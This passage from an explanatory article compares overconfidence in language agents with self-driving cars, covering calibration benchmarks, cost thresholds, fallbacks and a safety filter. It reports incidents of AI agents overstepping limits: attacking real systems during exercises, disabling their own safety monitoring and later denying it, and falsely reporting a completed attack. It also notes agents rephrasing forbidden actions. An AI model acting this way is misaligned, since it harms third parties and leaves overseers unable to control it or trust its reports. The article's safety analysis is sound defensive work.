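| Model | Vague household requests that led to a question | Share of those questions that were needed | Vague shopping requests that led to a question | Share of those questions that were needed |
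|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48% | 94% | 11% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 93% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 61% | 74% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 71% | 26% | 25% |

An agent that asked at random would be right to ask half the time. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked unnecessary questions but missed half of the vague requests, while DeepSeek caught nearly all of them by asking very often. The shopping results are harder to interpret because a request for any shirt under a certain price can be complete, and an agent that buys one without asking may not be making a mistake.

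The method still did better than asking for a single confidence score. On the household tasks, it scored 73% higher, averaged across the models, on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary questions. But it may slightly lower the success rate, which averaged 27.0% across all the tests, compared with 28.6% for the single score. Matsnev suggests that the extra instructions distract the model from its task.

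GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions remained too high in every test, with calibration errors between 24% and 66%. Asking the user to clarify a request doesn't help when the request is clear but the agent is wrong about the state of its files.

### Carrying doubt from step to step

An agent can also lose its doubts when it passes a result to the next step. Suppose one step finds that answer A is 60% likely and answer B is 40% likely, but passes on only A. If the next step finds evidence three times as likely under B as under A, the probability of B should rise to

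$$\frac{0.4\times 3}{0.4\times 3+0.6}\approx 67\%.$$

The agent can't make this correction if it has forgotten B.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps several candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed version of the model's internal information about it. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the probabilities. This avoids passing on a long written explanation of every doubt, which would slow each later step and require more computation.

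The researchers compared LProp with four other methods on four question sets and two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. LProp had the highest answer score in all eight comparisons and was also best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, Qwen3-8B scored 83% with LProp and 79% with the best rival method.

These results are promising for correcting an early mistake, but the agents in the experiments answered questions as evidence arrived in stages. They didn't change files or send messages, so a wrong belief couldn't do damage before the next evidence arrived. The method also keeps its initial list of candidate answers, so it can't add the right answer later if the list left it out.

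### Incidents outside the benchmarks

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database. An agent could do this because it falsely believed the database was a test copy, because it falsely believed it had permission, or because of a badly written command. The deletion alone doesn't establish what went wrong.

A security exercise run by Anthropic provides clearer evidence of a false belief. The agent, Claude, had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of data. Scientific American reports that Claude was told it had no internet access, but the test was accidentally connected to the internet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. The institute calls this unauthorised resource acquisition.

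People had given Claude the false belief, but that doesn't settle whether it should have continued. The institute compares the case to one in which an OpenAI model kept going after it had noticed a problem while reasoning. If Claude also had reason to doubt the instructions, its confidence in them was unfounded.

An invented example shows how little doubt should be enough to stop. Suppose one exercise in 500 is accidentally connected to the internet. A system that looks like a real company's appears in 5% of simulated exercises and in every connected one. When the agent finds such a system, the chance that it is real is

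$$\frac{0.002}{0.002+0.998\times 0.05}\approx 4\%.$$

The agent would be right to think it was probably still in a simulation. But if attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as pausing to ask, the action threshold is again about 0.1%, so it should pause.

Meta also gave a model internet access by mistake during a test, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. The damage was more serious, but the break-in doesn't show whether the model believed its target was simulated. Accidental access can't explain every such case, because the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in its own tests and recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by an agent using Claude Mythos 5. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these incidents was a lack of monitoring.

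In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents occurred during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. If the agents believed that their tasks allowed them to weaken the monitoring, they acted on a false belief about what they were permitted to do.

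The denial is a separate problem. An agent may sincerely deny an action if the record of that action is no longer in the text it can read. If the record is still there, the agent may have misread it or given a false report. If the agent's written reasoning mentions the action just before the denial, that would be strong evidence of false reporting. Investigators therefore need to know what the agent did and exactly what it could read when it made the denial. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators.

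They may need to keep those records for a long time. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Such misbehaviour doesn't always involve a false belief, since an agent can also break a rule it has understood correctly.

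Published incidents are also a poor guide to which models make the most mistakes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by evaluators, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Thirteen involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have tested it more thoroughly and described more of what it found. The evaluators warn that many public accounts contain too little detail to interpret with confidence.

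## Which lessons carry over to language agents

A car that brakes for a shadow and a language agent that tries to click a nonexistent button have both acted on a false belief, but the same remedy may not work for both. Engineers developed action thresholds, redundant sensors and fallback actions for machines that scan the road many times a second and can't undo a collision. Language agents work mostly with text and can often undo their actions.

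### Arguments for learning from cars

Missy Cummings, who has advised NHTSA on safety, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving software and language models both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether that is a steering command or a word. Both can therefore fail unpredictably. A car may behave differently on the same street when the sun is lower, and a language model may answer differently when the words of a question change order.

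In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected lidar data that correctly detected the bus. Language agents make a similar mistake when they trust what they expect to find on a page over what is there, as one agent did when it sent Mark's password to Mike.

The fact that self-driving cars and language models both rely on statistics is a weaker argument for applying lessons from one to the other. Weather forecasts also rely on statistics, and we can't tell from that alone whether they are overconfident or how to improve them. Cummings also claims that language models can't judge whether their estimates are good enough to act on, which is too strong for newer models. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 seldom asked an unnecessary question about household requests, although it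 missed half of the vague ones.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise basis for the comparison by defining hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in a system's output. Applying the definition requires specifying a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, the part of that world the system can observe; and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false in the reference world.

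In one example, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The page's code is the reference world, and it overrides the instruction. If the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway, its action falsely implies that the button exists. The Cruise bus crash fits the same description. The street was the reference world, the sensor readings were the view, and the software wrongly resolved a conflict between the lidar and its own estimate.

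Liu and colleagues separate false beliefs from planning errors, as crash investigators do. A third category, incentive errors, covers models that may represent their own uncertainty but have learned to sound confident. This category has no obvious counterpart in a car's object detector, whose output doesn't have to persuade anyone.

The definition works only where people can agree on a reference world. They can easily agree on what a web page contains, but it is harder to agree on whether anyone still needs a folder.

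Philip Koopman's book on the safety of AI that controls physical machines draws on robotaxis. In Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he argues that the lessons apply well beyond robotaxis. One that also applies to software with no physical body is that bug-free software can still be dangerous if its requirements are unsafe, as Koopman explains in Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*. He imagines a rental scooter that brakes when its software determines that the rider hasn't paid, without checking whether the scooter is moving. A language agent could likewise correctly follow a clean-up rule that deletes files people are using.

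Koopman does not claim that everything transfers. The programme for his talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) left other domains to audience questions.

### How agents differ from cars

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that advanced physical AI inherits the risks of language models but adds enough new ones to need its own research. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that some models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when they control a robot.

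The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* describes a typical physical failure as local, immediate and hard to reverse. It adds that robots running the same network can all fail in the same way at once. Language agents that share a model have the same problem, but many of their mistakes are easier to undo.

Agents also get much of their evidence from text they wrote themselves. A car receives new sensor data as it moves, so a shadow that looks solid from one angle may not from another. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup finished rather than failed. It then sees a message that is four times as likely if the backup finished, and writes "backup complete" in its notes. The right probability is now 80%. If the agent rereads the note twice and counts each reading as new evidence as strong as the message, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98.5%, even though rereading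 added no evidence.

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, warn that a language agent can become biased because the same model writes the text and interprets it. They add that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it several times until it no longer recognises the action as forbidden. A car can also repeat an error from frame to frame, so cars and language agents differ only in degree in this respect.

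Unlike a detector, which chooses among known classes, a language agent has no fixed list of possible beliefs. For example, a folder may be a copy, an original, a link to another folder, or a copy in which someone changed one file yesterday. If the agent never considered the last possibility, its 95% confidence that the folder is a copy is hard to interpret.

Finally, investigators can read a modular car's beliefs from its logs, because its planner uses the same list of objects that the car records. A language agent's written account of its beliefs, however, may not match what determines its next action.

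### Setting thresholds by cost

The formula for the action threshold applies unchanged to language agents, but using it requires a reasonable estimate of how bad each kind of mistake would be and a probability that is accurate near the threshold, and agents often lack both.

A car's planner chooses among a few kinds of action, such as braking and steering, and engineers can study in advance what harm each could do. The harm from an agent's command depends on its target, since the same command can delete a temporary file or a company's customer records. The agent can also be wrong about what a tool does, as in Bellay and colleagues' example of a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. Developers can reduce the problem by setting a confidence threshold for each tool based on the worst damage it could do.

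The probabilities are harder to fix, because the same stated number means different things in different models. Matsnev repeated the clarification test after raising the threshold for asking from a vagueness rating of 0.5 to 0.75. GPT-5.1 then asked about 4% of the vague household requests, down from 48%. DeepSeek still asked about 98% of them, and the share of its questions that were needed rose from 59% to 80%. Developers therefore have to fit the threshold to each model.

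An agent should follow some rules regardless of how much harm it expects from breaking them. In a talk, Koopman called for treating safety as a set of constraints to satisfy, instead of a single risk to minimise. For example, an agent shouldn't read private messages without permission just because it expects the harm to be small.

### Deleting a folder that may not be a copy

Suppose an agent that is freeing disk space is 95% sure that a folder is a disposable copy. The costs here are invented and measured in minutes of someone's work:

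- **Deleting:** this costs nothing if the folder is a copy and 1,000 minutes if it is the original.
- **Moving it to a recycle bin:** this always costs half a minute, plus 20 minutes to restore the folder if it is the original.
- **Checking first:** this costs two minutes and identifies 98% of originals, which the agent keeps. It deletes the rest.

The expected time lost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 minutes for deleting, 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 minutes for moving, and 2 + 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 3 minutes for checking. The last column shows the results if the agent is overconfident and only 70% of such folders are copies.

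| Action | Expected cost if 95% are copies | Expected cost if 70% are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 50 | 300 |
| Move to a recycle bin | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Check, then delete | 3 | 8 |
| Check with a method that misses half of the originals, then delete | 27 | 152 |

Moving the folder is best in both columns. Deleting would be the better choice only if the agent were more than 99.95% sure. Overconfidence adds 250 minutes to the expected time lost by deleting, but only five to the expected time lost by moving. Calibration therefore matters much less when an agent can undo its action, which a car rarely can in an emergency.

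The result depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If one original in ten stayed in the bin until the system emptied it, the expected time lost by moving the folder would rise to 6.4 minutes in the first column. Checking first would then be better, and moving the folder after the check would be slightly better still, at about 2.6 minutes.

### Keeping doubts alive

Doubts help only if later steps receive them and use them properly. Language agents can pass doubts on more easily than cars can, because an agent can write "probably a copy, but I haven't compared the dates", while a car's tracker can pass on only the kinds of information its interface supports.

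Matsnev tested whether this helps. In one version, the agents stated their confidence at each step but couldn't see those statements later. In another, the agents could still see the statements and the reasons for them in their history. Keeping them there raised the measure that combines missed and unnecessary questions by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Task success fell by less than a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

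Adding the separate rating of vagueness improved the questions further, but the agents' success rate slipped again. Most of the loss came on harder tasks, and on simulated websites the rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some failed runs, the agents wrote at length about whether the request was clear but gave only a cursory reason for their next action.

Even if an agent keeps track of its uncertainty at each step, combining those estimates is difficult. One simple method multiplies the confidence the agent states at each step. On household tasks, this method ranked GPT-5.1's successful runs above its failed ones in 91% of pairs. Replacing the stated confidences with random numbers worked about as well, at 92%, because long runs usually failed and multiplying more numbers below one gives a smaller result, whatever the numbers mean.

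Multiplying the success rates of single steps is also valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and found that a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. Multiplication therefore underestimated the chance of completing several steps without an error.

### Checking with an independent source

As with a car's sensors, a second check helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. If an agent and a checker each miss 10% of harmful actions, the share that both miss is 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

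Two copies of a language model that read the same notes could easily make the same errors. Lin and colleagues looked for correlated errors in chains of questions under four conditions. They found a correlation only when the model's chains of reasoning shared a context, and it was small enough to be due to chance. This is a weak reason to keep the agent's notes from the checker, but doing so has little downside.

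Language agents have a big advantage over self-driving cars, because ordinary software can check many facts about a computer exactly. A program can list a folder's contents or compare two files bit by bit without relying on a language model's judgement. A car's sensors can't check the state of the street as directly. But a file comparison can only show that two copies are identical, not whether a colleague still needs the second one.

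Where no reliable check exists, developers may use a simulator or another language model instead. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) cautions that both are fallible, and that a simulated test guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes. The system also has to act on the check's result. In the bus crash, Cruise's car rejected a second source of information that was correct.

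### Having a safe fallback

A fallback action needs a trigger and a safe state that the system can reach in time. Agents can often reach a safe state by pausing and asking. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes giving agents an operational design domain and a minimal risk condition, as cars have. The domain would cover permission as well as ability. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but not be allowed to at certain hours.

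Pausing isn't always safe or useful. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither the old nor the new version working. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) describes agents that control X-ray experiments and hand control back to a person when their confidence is too low. To follow a crack growing at one micrometre per second in steps of 100 nanometres, such an agent would have to complete each cycle of measuring and reacting within 10 milliseconds. Sending one large image over a typical fast network takes about 80 milliseconds, and a person would be far too slow to take over.

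Asking a human for help can fail even when there is time to ask. Koopman told the Center for Auto Safety about a Waymo car that stopped at a red light and asked a remote assistant whether the light was red. The assistant said it was green, the car drove on, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid it. People who approve agents' requests could make similar mistakes, especially if their employer judges them by speed. If many agents stop at once, their requests could also overwhelm the people who answer them, as requests from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

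A fallback that depends on an agent's own doubt may never trigger when the agent is confidently wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a solution from robotics, in which an advanced controller may act only under certified conditions and a simpler, safe controller takes over otherwise. For a language agent, the equivalent could be a permission system that blocks deletions outside one folder, however sure the agent is. This would work against confident errors and rephrased requests, but only for hazards its designers foresaw. According to the paper, no unifying theory explains how the guarantees of several such layers combine.

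### Counting errors against exposure

A developer can record every command an agent runs, so counting exposure to a hazard should be easier than it is for cars. The count has to cover the actions that could cause the error. To estimate how often an agent deletes the wrong folder, a developer should divide its wrong deletions by all its deletions, not by its tasks or hours of work. If 3,000 deletions in separate projects include no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000 for the error rate. The same result would be much weaker evidence if all the deletions took place in one project.

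By restoring the files before each run, developers can put an agent through the same situation 1,000 times, which no road test allows. These runs give a precise error rate for that situation but little information about others.

Errors are harder to count in language agents. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that has to carry out a five-step cyberattack, succeeds after completing only the first and last steps, and reports completing all five. Developers should therefore count errors using the tools' records and the resulting files, not the agent's reports.

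Counting failures can also hide the most serious ones. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose that 998 of 1,000 failures waste one minute each and the other two waste 10,000 minutes each. Those two account for 95% of the wasted time, yet a reviewer who examines 100 failures at random has an 81% chance of seeing neither. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries set specific targets for the probability of catastrophic failures. Agent developers could set such targets too.

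### Direct tests

Few studies have applied a method from driving or robotics to language agents and measured the result. The most direct test comes from Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They adapted the safety filter, which consists of a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that can replace it, and a rule for switching between them. The monitor estimates a value

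$$V=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t}\,\ell(s_t),$$

where ℓ is the distance to failure in state s at time t, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle, and π is a possible fallback policy. V is the closest the system will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on. If V is negative, even the best fallback comes too late.

The researchers trained a small language model called ReGuard to act as both monitor and fallback. In the main test, it steered a simulated car using a written description of the obstacles.

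| Model steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 40% | 59% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
| Similar filter with exact knowledge of the scene | 85% | 13% |

ReGuard was trained in this simulation and the GPT models weren't, so the comparison favours ReGuard. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on another language model's assessment of each action instead of on the action's outcome. That model reached the goal in only 44% of runs, which is a good reason to train on outcomes.

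Pandya and colleagues also tested filters that stepped in only when another model was steering towards danger. A filter that stopped the car had the fewest failures, partly because the simulation ended when the car stopped, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a filter. Adding a fallback policy barely helped if the monitor checked only one step ahead, because it detected danger too late. ReGuard's monitor and fallback, which were trained together, had the highest success rate.

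ReGuard was itself overconfident. Its monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback couldn't recover.

There is much less evidence from the kind of work agents usually do. In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model on which ReGuard was based succeeded with five, so ReGuard's improvement over it could easily be chance.

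ReGuard's training also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and many tasks don't have one. In the folder example, a developer could simulate the file system, but couldn't easily simulate the colleague who needs one of the deleted files a month later.
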